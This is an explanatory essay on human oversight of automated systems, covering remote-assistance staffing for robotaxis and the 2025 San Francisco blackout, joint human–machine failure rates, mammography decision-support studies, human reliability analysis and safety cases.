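An organisation can plant test cases to give supervisors more to find. Bainbridge warns against doing this by making the automation fail more often, because operators will then stop trusting it. Screening programmes could instead add images with known cancers to a radiologist's list. But *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* points out that a higher proportion of cancers may unconsciously change how readily radiologists flag an image. Their results on the planted cases might then not reflect their ordinary work. Staging a hazard on public roads would be dangerous, so these tests belong on a closed track or in a simulator.

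Bainbridge suggests that operators maintain their manual skill by taking hands-on control for a short period in every shift, or by practising on a simulator where that is impossible. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so training should teach general strategies as well as set responses.

In the Polish study, the 19 doctors did an average of 34 colonoscopies each without AI in the three months after AI was introduced, and their detection rate still fell. If the fall was a real loss of skill, this much unaided practice wasn't enough to prevent it. One possible reason is that doctors who miss a growth usually don't find out, so practice on cases with known answers might work better.

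*Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes* (Manheim, 2018) proposes that, instead of watching continuously, people set limits on what the system may do and revise them as conditions change, while the software makes the fast decisions within those limits. This suits human speed much better than watching for an error that leaves two seconds to react. But it depends on automatic detection of changed conditions, which can fail, and Manheim knew of no existing system of this kind.

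### Protection or blame

The case for supervisors is strongest during testing, when developers expect the system to fail and frequent failures give the supervisor practice and a reason to stay alert. An attentive supervisor would probably have prevented the Tempe crash. People can also handle situations that no designer planned for. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that safety specialists too often treat the variability of human performance as a liability, even though training, procedures and automation would seldom work without it.

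*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes cases in which a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the reputation of the technology and its builders. The term compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which early headlines blamed on human error. Operators had made the accident worse by shutting off pumps, but the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling-water level, which they needed to know.

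The Tempe crash fits this description only in part. The supervisor had a clear view and enough time, and she was breaking a rule she had been taught. But Uber had given her a task that people do badly, taken away her colleague and neglected to check on her. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. The NTSB doesn't assign legal blame, but people who read only the first sentence of its finding may blame her alone.

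A company can measure whether supervisors add protection by staging system failures on a closed track, without warning and well into a shift, and counting how many supervisors respond in time. If attentive supervisors usually don't respond in time, the company has no good grounds for counting them as a safeguard, or for blaming one who fails in the same way on the road.

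## How many people are needed, and what happens when many systems ask at once

A car can get remote help only if an assistant is free. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. Whether that is enough depends on how often the vehicles request help, how long each response takes, and whether the requests arrive one at a time or all at once.

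### Offered load and waiting

Call-centre planners start with the offered load, the average number of staff who would be busy if no request ever had to wait. It is the number of requests per hour, *λ*, multiplied by the handling time in hours, *h*:

$$a = \lambda h.$$

Companies don't publish how often their vehicles send requests for help, so the rates here are assumptions. If each of 3,000 vehicles sends one request every two hours and each answer takes half a minute, the staff get 1,500 requests an hour. That is 750 minutes of work, which keeps 12.5 people busy on average.

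Thirteen people could keep up comfortably only if the requests came at an even pace. In practice several arrive together and then none for a few seconds, and nobody can save up idle seconds for later. The Erlang C model, named after the Danish mathematician A. K. Erlang, who studied telephone traffic, shows how much this matters. With *c* people and an offered load *a* smaller than *c*, the chance that a request has to wait is

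$$P(\text{wait}) = \frac{\dfrac{a^c}{c!}\cdot\dfrac{c}{c-a}}{\displaystyle\sum_{k=0}^{c-1}\frac{a^k}{k!} + \dfrac{a^c}{c!}\cdot\dfrac{c}{c-a}},$$

and the average wait over all requests is $P(\text{wait}) \times h/(c-a)$. For a load of 12.5 and a handling time of 30 seconds, this gives:

| People available | Share of their time spent answering | Requests that wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
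| 13 | 96% | 85% | 51 s |
| 14 | 89% | 59% | 12 s |
| 15 | 83% | 40% | 4.8 s |
| 16 | 78% | 26% | 2.3 s |
| 18 | 69% | 10% | 0.6 s |
| 20 | 63% | 4% | 0.1 s |

Cutting the staff from 16 people to 13, a reduction of less than a fifth, makes the average wait 22 times as long. Waits stay short because assistants are idle for a third of their shift, though a manager who sees this may be tempted to cut the team.

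The model assumes that requests are independent and that anyone can answer any of them. Waymo's assistants take only the types of request they are certified for, so some may sit idle while others have a queue. Breaks also increase the number of people needed. In its letter to Senator Markey, May Mobility describes 80 minutes of breaks in a working day of eight and a quarter hours, so it would have to roster about 24 people to keep 20 at their screens.

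One person might also handle several requests at once. Colley and colleagues found this feasible within limits, and their participants were more satisfied with two requests than with one. But the participants were alert and rested, unlike people in the fifth hour of a surge.

### What a staffing ratio reveals

Waymo's published figures imply that its cars get, on average, at most 106 seconds of human attention per ride. Seventy assistants on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and the cars give more than 400,000 rides a week. Human Progress argues from the same ratio that the cars can't be "just remote-controlled cars", and it is right on this narrow point. It adds that Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, a rule they have since loosened.

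The ratio is a poor measure of safety, though. A company could reach one person per 43 vehicles because its cars rarely need help, or because it leaves them waiting for it.

Pavement delivery is one of the few other sectors with published ratios. Rojas (2026), in *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*, cites figures from The Korea Times for the robots that Woowa Brothers runs in Seoul under the Baemin name. One operator there now supervises more than 20 robots, up from two or three at the start. Over the same period, interventions per delivery fell to about an eighth of their initial level. These figures fit the offered load calculation, in which one person can look after about eight times as many robots if each needs an eighth of the help.

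The robots cover 99.2% of their distance without help. If they also need help 0.8% of the time, 20 robots keep one operator busy 16% of the time, and two or more need help at once about 1% of the time. The 1% figure assumes that the robots get stuck independently, which they won't when snow covers every pavement. The ratio of robots to operators also doesn't transfer directly to taxis, because a small robot waiting on a pavement usually blocks less than a car in a traffic lane.

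### When 800 cars ask every five minutes

Suppose a power cut affects 800 vehicles in one city, and each now asks for help every five minutes. If each request takes a minute to handle, the resulting 9,600 requests an hour would keep 160 people busy. Waymo's 70 assistants are more than five times the number needed for the ordinary load in the earlier example, but less than half the number needed here, even if they ignore every other city.

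Erlang C can't be used here, because its queue would grow forever. A queue of cars levels off, since a waiting car makes no new requests. Seventy people can handle 70 one-minute requests a minute, so each of the 800 cars gets help every 11.4 minutes on average. It spends four of those minutes driving, one being helped and 6.4 waiting. If cars stand still while they wait, about 450 of the 800 are standing in the queue at any moment. If the signals all fail at once, about 320 cars are waiting after five minutes and more than 400 after ten.

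If one hour in every thousand were like this, the average load would rise only from 12.5 to about 12.7, so such hours would be almost invisible in average figures.

### The San Francisco blackout

Something like this happened on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electricity substation helped leave nearly a third of San Francisco without power. The timeline combines a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (Waymo, 2026) with the city's reply, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026).

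| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:00 | Some traffic signals go dark, and Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble |
| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and replies slow down |
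| After 17:14 | A stopped Waymo car holds up an ambulance, which arrives 40 minutes late |
| 17:43 | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service |
| 18:00–20:00 | The city gets its largest number of reports about the cars |

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests created a backlog. Because the cars were designed to wait for an answer, some stayed at the intersections and added to the congestion.

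Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. The total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams, so it overstates the effect of the backlog. Waymo knew of 62 cars that its own crews or tow trucks had to fetch, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

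The backlog explains most of the stops better than lost mobile connections do, because the cars usually drove on in the end. Experts had at first suspected lost connections, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported, and the published figures can't rule them out in some places.

Emergency services trying to get cars moved also had to wait. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a single call, mostly on hold. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, records that Waymo blamed the slow hotline on the same surge in requests.

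Waymo and the city disagree about how much harm this did. Waymo told the commission of a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved, while the city counted at least four. The city identified 42 incidents involving automated vehicles, up from six the previous Saturday, and thinks this is an undercount because its staff had more urgent work than filling in reports.

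### A failure of management or of design

Philip Koopman, the safety researcher who reconstructed the Cruise crash, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure. He thought Waymo couldn't handle so many cars needing help at once and should have suspended service as soon as the cars started having problems. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo's representatives said at a city hearing that they had waited to suspend service so passengers could finish their trips, and that the power company's estimates for restoring electricity had been too optimistic.

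The wish to finish trips is a reason not to cancel them, but it doesn't explain why the service kept accepting new ones for almost an hour after the surge began. There had also been a warning in June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls to the hotline during an emergency, lasting 38 minutes in all, without getting an effective response. Koopman's criticism therefore seems fair but incomplete, because the cars were designed to wait for confirmation, however long that took. With a different rule, the same backlog would have blocked fewer streets.

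In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith writes that a car that simply pauses in an active lane, where a human driver wouldn't, is arguably Level 3 rather than Level 4. He also suspects that the industry has poor systems for sorting and assigning requests once they exceed capacity, which could make delays grow beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause.

### Why requests come together

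Every car in a fleet runs the same software, so a situation that makes one car uncertain will make the others uncertain too. Cars in one city also share the weather, the power grid, the mobile network and the depots. Waymo introduced its confirmation rule during early deployment, when a few cars requesting confirmation at once was no problem, and extended it to the whole fleet as the fleet grew.

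Stopped cars then cause other cars to stop. Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, and a car stuck behind a stalled one may send its own request for help.

Even small clusters of tasks raise the number of people needed. Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, study remote centres where each call for help creates a batch of tasks, because several people look at possible versions of the scene ahead. They distinguish the chance that everyone is busy when a batch arrives from the chance that the batch contains more tasks than there are free people. These chances are the same when tasks arrive one at a time, but a batch of ten is too large for a centre with only three people free.

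A rough rule for independent requests is to add spare staff equal to twice the square root of the load. For a load of 12.5, that is about seven spare people, or 20 in total. If the same requests came in groups of seven, for example because a closed street stopped seven cars at a time, the number of busy people would fluctuate about twice as much, and the centre would need about 14 spare people.

Under the square-root rule, large fleets need few spare staff relative to their load. For example, a load of 160 needs only about 25 spare people. The number is this small because independent requests average out. But a blackout raises the load of every car in the area at the same time, so the extra staff needed grow in proportion to the number of cars there.

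### Preparing for a surge

The number of cars that one event can affect is the easiest thing to control in advance. In the example, each car in the blackout needs a fifth of a person's time, so 70 people can support at most 350 of them, and fewer if other cities still need help. A company could add staff or keep fewer cars in one area. Koopman and Missy Cummings want extra permit requirements for fleets above a certain size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, and San Francisco wants emergency plans that grow with the fleet.

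Keeping 90 extra assistants idle for a rare evening would be expensive, and they would get little practice. Companies can instead train people who normally do other work. Aurora (2026) has retrained some of its former vehicle operators as remote assistants, although it doesn't describe them as a reserve. Zoox says in its letter to the senator that it tracks how busy its staff are in real time and will call in more of them, transfer sessions to another centre or make fewer robotaxis available. Reducing the number of robotaxis is the most dependable of these measures, because it works even when no more people can be found. Waymo told the city that it had improved its staffing for major incidents but gave no numbers.

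Somebody also has to watch the whole fleet. In *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads*, a fleet manager does this and passes tasks to operators, who each handle one vehicle. A fleet manager who takes over a vehicle becomes an operator. Taking over is tempting when many vehicles need help at once, but it leaves nobody to decide when to withdraw the cars.

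When a queue does form, the staff should follow a standard rule: divide the harm done by each minute of delay by the time the answer takes, and start with the highest result rather than the oldest request. Suppose one assistant has ten requests from cars at dark signals. Each takes one minute to answer, and each minute of delay does 5 units of harm. An eleventh request then arrives from a car blocking an ambulance. It takes two minutes to answer, and each minute of delay does 100 units of harm. Answering in order of arrival causes 1,475 units of harm in total. Taking the ambulance case first causes 575, and each of the other cars waits only two minutes longer.

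A car may not detect that it is blocking an ambulance, so a call from a dispatcher should move its request to the front. If four robotaxis are stopped in a row, answering the other three is no use until the first has moved. Checks on whether a cabin is clean can wait until the next day. Even with ranking, when requests arrive fast enough to need 160 people and only 70 are available, more than half will go unanswered, and the company has to decide in advance what those cars will do.

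One answer can sometimes serve the whole fleet. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals, its director of product management said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This is probably the most effective of Waymo's changes, because it removes the cause of the surge in requests. But one mistake can then affect hundreds of cars, so the instruction should have a boundary and an expiry time. A car that detects a lit signal or a police officer directing traffic should follow the signal or officer instead.

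Withdrawal has to start early because it takes time and creates work. Cars leaving the area must cross the same dark signals, and in December some of the facilities they were returning to had no power. This may partly explain why reports to the city peaked after Waymo had suspended service. Waymo has since added alerts for sudden increases in requests about failed signals. In the example above, more than 400 cars were waiting after ten minutes, so an hour of discussion after an alert would be too long. It would be better to stop new trips automatically once requests occupy a set share of the available staff, and to let a manager reverse that.

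Finally, a car needs a time limit on its request for help. If no answer comes within, say, 30 seconds, a car at a traffic light that is out could treat the junction as a four-way stop if its view is clear, and otherwise turn off the road and park. The safer choice depends on the junction, but either is usually better than waiting in the lane until someone answers.

Remote staff can't solve every problem that affects many systems at once. During the July 2026 holiday, gridlock drained the batteries of idling Waymo cars, which then blocked traffic for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). Remote advice can't move a car with a flat battery, so recovery crews need the same kind of planning as remote assistants.

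### The price of asking less often

Most of these problems would shrink if the cars sent fewer questions, and Waymo is moving toward that. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* describes a choice between playing it safe, which may obstruct traffic, and driving through so that other cars can move. However, some of the questions presumably prevented mistakes, and those mistakes will now happen.

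The company can reduce the number of questions by giving the car better information or by letting it act with less certainty, and the choice matters. Suppose a car detects no light at a signal. On an ordinary day, perhaps one signal in 10,000 is dark, and the car fails to detect a lit one once in 20,000 times. The chance that the signal is dark is only about two in three, so asking makes sense. If the car has data showing that 90% of signals in the area have lost power, the chance rises above 99.999%, and asking whether the signal is dark is pointless. The data doesn't show whether the cross traffic will stop, which may have been the harder part of the question.

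Even if none of the 7,000 crossings went wrong, the true rate of unsafe crossings could be as high as about one in 2,300, at 95% confidence. Some of the cars also had a person's confirmation, so the figure doesn't measure how well the cars do without it.

Waymo could use its records to find out how often assistants told a car not to cross at a dark signal, and how often they were right. Suppose the cars asked an assistant at 1,400 of the 7,000 crossings. If one reply in 10,000 was a justified "no", the checks would have prevented an unsafe crossing on about one such day in seven, and dropping them would be an easy decision if they were delaying ambulances. If one in 100 was, the checks would have prevented 14 unsafe crossings that day, and Waymo would do better to keep them and find more people to answer.

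## Calculating how safe people and machine are together

Suppose a train's camera software misses 1% of obstacles on the track, and a person watching the same pictures misses 10%. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.1% as the share of obstacles that both miss. This is correct only if the person also misses 10% of the obstacles that the software misses. But some obstacles, such as a grey rock at dusk, are hard for both to detect, so the true figure is probably higher, perhaps several times higher.

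### The joint failure formula

The correct calculation uses the person's failure rate in the cases where the machine has failed:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(\text{machine fails}) \times P(\text{person fails} \mid \text{machine fails}).$$

Testing the person on ordinary cases gives 10%, which is the wrong number for the second factor. Suppose a tenth of the cases are hard and the rest are easy, with these error rates:

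| Cases | Share of cases | Machine errs | Person misses | Both fail, per 100,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 0.2% | 6% | 11 |
| Hard | 10% | 8.2% | 46% | 377 |
| All | 100% | 1% | 10% | 388 |

The average error rates are still 1% for the machine and 10% for the person, but both fail together in about 0.39% of cases, nearly four times the 0.1% obtained by multiplying the two rates. Of the machine's 1,000 errors, 820 are in the hard cases, where the person also does badly. The person therefore misses 39% of the machine's errors.

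Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, write joint failure in an equivalent way, as the product of the averages plus a covariance. If *m* and *h* are the machine's and the person's error rates for a given kind of case,

$$P(\text{both fail}) = \bar{m}\,\bar{h} + \operatorname{cov}(m, h).$$

The covariance measures how far the two error rates rise and fall together. On hard cases, the machine's error rate is 7.2 percentage points above its average and the person's is 36 points above theirs. On easy cases, the rates are 0.8 and 4 points below average. Multiplying each pair of differences, weighting by the share of cases and summing gives 0.1 × 0.072 × 0.36 + 0.9 × 0.008 × 0.04, or about 0.29%. Adding the 0.1% from multiplying the two average error rates gives 0.39% again.

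A person whose mistakes differ from the machine's would be far more useful. Someone who missed 1% of the hard cases and 11% of the easy ones would also miss 10% overall, but only 0.028% of cases would be missed by both the person and the machine. If we knew only the two averages, the joint failure rate could be anywhere from zero to 1%.

Even the 0.39% figure is based on the assumptions that the person's and the machine's errors are independent within each group and that the person forms a view without being influenced by the machine. If some of the hard cases are much harder than others for both, the true figure is higher.

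### When the person has the last word

The formula describes a system in which one correct answer is enough, for example because either the software or the person can stop the train. Such a system also stops the train when either one raises a false alarm.

If the person makes the final decision, a second kind of failure appears, because the person can overrule a machine that was right:

$$P(\text{failure}) = P(M_f)\,P(H_f \mid M_f) + P(M_s)\,P(H_f \mid M_s).$$

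Here $M_f$ and $M_s$ mean that the machine failed or succeeded, and $H_f$ that the person's final decision was wrong. Suppose the machine alone fails in 1% of cases, and the person lets through 39% of its errors and wrongly overturns 0.5% of its correct answers. The total failure rate is then 0.39% + 0.50%, or about 0.88%. The person catches most of the machine's errors but reduces the failure rate by only about an eighth.

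Strigini and colleagues use this second formula for breast screening, where software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram and a radiologist or other trained reader decides whether to recall the woman. They illustrate it with invented but realistic numbers for women who have cancer:

| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Share in a trial | 80% | 20% |
| Share in practice | 90% | 10% |
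| Software fails to mark the cancer | 7% | 41% |
| Reader misses it although the software marked it | 14% | 40% |
| Reader misses it when the software failed | 18% | 90% |

With these rates, readers miss 23.5% of cancers in the trial but 18.9% in practice, only because the trial has a larger share of difficult cases. Anyone applying a trial result elsewhere therefore needs to reweight it for the mix of cases there.

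The example also shows that better software would help most with difficult cancers, even though they are much rarer than easy ones. Cutting the software's failures on difficult cancers by 90% lowers the share of cancers missed in practice from 18.9% to 17.1%. The same improvement on easy cancers lowers it only to 18.7%, because readers find most of those anyway. Even with perfect software, 16.6% would be missed unless the readers also improved, and more if the software made them complacent.

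### Prompts that changed readers' decisions

The same group at City University London tested these ideas on a real product, R2 ImageChecker. A British trial had already compared 50 readers' decisions on 180 sets of mammograms with and without the software's marks, known as prompts, and found no significant difference. But the software missed too few cancers in that trial to show how readers behave when it fails.

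Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, therefore assembled 60 cases, 30 of them cancers, and chose the cancers so that the software had missed 20 of them. Twenty readers from the earlier trial saw the cases with prompts. These readers did worse than expected, so the researchers showed the same cases to 19 other readers without prompts. The table gives the share of correct decisions.

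| Cases | With prompts | Without prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cancers the software marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| 11 cancers with marks only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| 9 cancers with no marks | 21% | 46% |
| 12 healthy women, with marks | 92% | 87% |
| 18 healthy women, no marks | 94% | 88% |

Readers with prompts found 52% of the cancers, and readers without them found 68%. The software put about two marks on an average case, most of them false alarms, so an image with no marks may have looked reassuring. Because of automation bias, some readers may have searched such an image less carefully. Others may have noticed something suspicious but dismissed it because the software had not marked it, although its makers intended it only to draw attention to features, not to judge them.

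Readers were not randomly assigned to the two groups, and the table suggests the groups may have differed. Readers with prompts also found fewer of the correctly marked cancers, though that difference was not statistically significant, and they cleared more healthy women. They may simply have been more reluctant to recall anyone. If that explains the 9-point gap on correctly marked cancers, it could also explain about 9 points of the 25-point gap on unmarked ones, leaving 16 points, which would still be a large effect.

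Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the images, but the difference remained when they were left out (61% against 73%). The questionnaire results are more worrying for anyone who relies on staff to notice a failing machine. Of the ten readers who returned it, four thought the software had missed its usual share of cancers, and five found its prompts more useful than before.

Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, then reanalysed the earlier trial, in which every reader had seen every case with and without prompts. They ranked readers by the share of cancers they recalled minus the share of healthy women they recalled, and ranked cancers by how many readers missed them without prompts. They found two effects that the average over all readers had hidden. With prompts, the 44 less skilled readers found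 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers, while the six most skilled found 14.5 percentage points fewer of the 15 harder ones (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7).

The researchers drew the dividing lines after looking at the data, and six readers is a very small sample. Readers who rank highest on one test also tend to do a little worse on the next, whatever tool they use. Povyakalo and colleagues considered this explanation and thought it unlikely to matter much, but settling the question would require a new trial.

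Their figures also show how much errors can overlap in practice. The software correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only 4 of the 15 harder ones. Without the software, the less skilled readers found 90% of the easier cancers and 29% of the harder ones. Multiplying the overall miss rates predicts that such a reader and the software would both miss the same 8% of cancers. Calculating separately for easier and harder cancers gives 14%, not counting any effect of the software's prompts on the reader.

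### Experiments on human–AI combinations

Similar results appear outside breast screening. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and both together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations.

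The outcome depended heavily on which of the two was better. Where people were, adding AI improved on both (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI was, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments with the same design throughout, the AI was right 73% of the time at two different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
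| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people can tell when to trust the AI only if they are good at the task themselves. In more than 95% of the systems they covered, a person made the final decision.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's newer analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), covers generative AI and used AI agents to search the literature and extract data. It includes 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People and AI together again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.35), although only 171 results allowed the second comparison. Results were better where the person and the AI did different parts of the task. That favours asking remote assistants only about visible facts, but the finding is a correlation and the researchers call it exploratory.

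Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, think this picture is too pessimistic. They reanalysed the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 had told participants whether their answers were right. When participants got both feedback and an explanation of the AI's output, the combination tended to do better than either partner alone (*g* = 0.30, though the uncertainty range includes zero). With explanations but no feedback, it did worse than the better partner alone (*g* = −0.31). No study had varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies may explain the gap. Feedback is still easy to try with remote assistants, who may otherwise never learn what happened after they answered.

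AI advice may do the most harm when the AI's output is uncertain. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School described a randomised study of 227 radiologists in which AI help did not improve average accuracy, and uncertain AI advice made the radiologists perform worse. He proposes leaving cases with uncertain AI outputs to clinicians, who would see the AI's advice only if they were unsure themselves.

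These experiments measure average performance, whereas safety often depends on a few disastrous errors. A person who slightly lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if they catch the one mistake in 10,000 that would kill somebody. But a company that keeps a person for that reason has to show, with evidence other than average performance, that the person catches such mistakes.

### Human reliability analysis

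Engineers in nuclear power and other dangerous industries have estimated human error rates since the 1960s. In their methods, known together as human reliability analysis, an analyst typically divides a job into steps, gives each step a basic error probability and adjusts it for the conditions. If misreading a display has a basic probability of 1%, and the analyst judges that time pressure doubles it and a poor screen triples it, the estimate becomes 6%.

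One of the oldest methods, THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), also covers errors that depend on each other. The analyst chooses a level of dependence by judgement alone, and a formula uses it to raise the second error's probability. For a basic probability of 10%, low dependence gives 14.5%, moderate gives 23% and high gives 55%. The 39% in the obstacle example lies between moderate and high. An analyst who chose "low" would put joint failure at 0.145%, less than half the true figure.

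*A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists inconsistent expert judgement and too little checking against simulator data among the weaknesses of early methods of human reliability analysis. Later methods, such as CREAM, model how people perceive and decide, but take more time and expertise to apply. An international study published by the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, compared the methods' predictions with how real crews handled simulated accidents. *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* attributes differences between analysts to a lack of clear guidance in the methods.

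Error probabilities transfer poorly to new tasks. A figure for a trained crew following a written procedure in a control room is little help in predicting the errors of someone who has eight seconds to interpret a street they have never seen. The software also selects which cases reach a remote assistant, so a new software version can change the assistant's error rate even if the assistant has not changed. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) likewise notes the limits of generic methods and the value of versions adapted to a particular setting.

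Human reliability analysis is still useful for finding the steps where a mistake would matter and the conditions that make it likely. The organisation operating the system should then measure how often its own staff make errors at those steps.

### Messages in both directions

A joint failure can also begin in the exchange between person and machine, even if each has done its own part correctly. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose a way to look for such failures at the design stage:

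1. Draw what the person and the machine each do, side by side, as two cycles of observing, interpreting, deciding and acting.
2. Mark every point where information passes from one to the other.
3. Go through a general list of failures for each message. For the machine's output, the list covers accuracy, bias, variability, stability, uncertainty and robustness. For the person, it asks whether they use the output as the designer intended, rely on it wrongly, abuse it or ignore it.
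4. Rewrite each failure in terms of the actual task.
5. Trace its causes and its effects through the drawing.

In one example, software at an imaginary airport recommends a new landing order when an aircraft asks to land unexpectedly. This can fail if the recommendation keeps changing or the controller can't understand it in time. The cause may be unusual traffic near the limit of what the software can handle. The controller may then follow the advice without understanding it or, after several bad experiences, stop looking at it.

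The example works out failures only for messages from machine to controller. For remote assistance, the replies need the same treatment, because a car may act on them within seconds. Applied to a car that asks about a school bus, the method might give:

| Direction | Failure | Possible effect | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car to person | The picture has frozen | A correct answer about an old scene | A visible clock that stops with the picture |
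| Car to person | The question changes while the person is reading it | An answer to the earlier question | Keep the question fixed until the reply |
| Car to person | The screen shows the software's own guess | The person repeats the guess | Hide the guess until the person has answered |
| Person to car | The reply goes to the wrong request | The car acts on an answer about another street | A request number that the reply must match |
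| Person to car | The software treats a repeated guess as new evidence | The car becomes surer without good reason | Give such replies less weight |
| Person to car | The car often rejects good advice | The person stops taking care | Show the person what the car did |

Tracing the effects of failures also reveals shared causes, such as a frozen video link that would mislead a second assistant as well as the first. A list of failures therefore shows which probabilities shouldn't be multiplied together because the failures aren't independent, though the probabilities themselves have to come from elsewhere.

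### Joining the pieces in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. It starts with one claim, such as "the car does not pass school buses that are loading", and divides it into smaller claims until each one rests on a test result, an analysis or other evidence.

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes AMLAS, a method for assuring the safety of the learned component. Its six stages cover the component's role in the system, its safety requirements, its data, its training, its verification and its deployment. Each stage produces evidence and part of the safety argument. In the worked example, a car's software detects road signs, and one dangerous failure is missing a stop sign and entering a junction at speed.

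AMLAS starts from the system's safety requirements, which engineers have to derive from a hazard analysis of the whole system. Even a perfect AMLAS argument for a detector therefore can't show that a remote assistant will answer correctly or that anyone will be free to answer. A system-level argument has to cover these claims and set limits on how much each part may contribute to failure.

Suppose a company wants no more than 1 in 10,000 encounters with a loading school bus to end in the car passing it. There are two ways for this to happen, and their probabilities add up:

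$$P(\text{passes}) = P(\text{wrong without asking}) + P(\text{asks}) \times P(\text{person wrong} \mid \text{asks}).$$

The company could allow half of the total, 1 in 20,000, for errors the software makes without asking the assistant, and the other half for signals the assistant misses when asked. It would use AMLAS to argue that the software stays within its half. If the car asks in 2% of these encounters, the assistant may miss no more than 0.25% of the active signals in them. An assistant who misses 2% would miss eight times as many as allowed.

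The company might then add a final camera check before the car moves, and claim that it catches seven of every eight wrong replies. But the car requested help because its cameras produced an unclear result, so the check is likely to fail in those same cases. This is the covariance problem again, and the safety case needs evidence from these scenes specifically.

Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for the British nuclear regulator, warns against treating a model's confidence value as a probability or using it in reliability calculations. This is stricter than the National Academies' position that learned components should provide calibrated probabilities. A reasonable compromise is to use the car's confidence value to trigger requests for human help, but to rely only on error rates counted in tests for the calculations in the safety case.

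### The rule of three

If a system has handled *n* cases without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. The rule follows from asking how large the failure rate *p* could be before a clean record became surprising. The chance of no failure in *n* independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

as the upper limit at 95% confidence. A single failure raises the number of cases needed by more than half.

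| Failure rate to support | Cases needed with no failure | Cases needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | about 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | about 47,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | about 4.7 million |

This is why multiplying error rates is tempting. In the obstacle example, it takes 300 error-free cases to support a 1% error rate for the machine and 30 to support a 10% rate for the person. Multiplying those rates gives 0.1% for the two together, which would take 3,000 error-free cases to support directly. Multiplication seems to save about nine-tenths of the testing, but it assumes that the person and the machine err independently, which the larger test would have checked.

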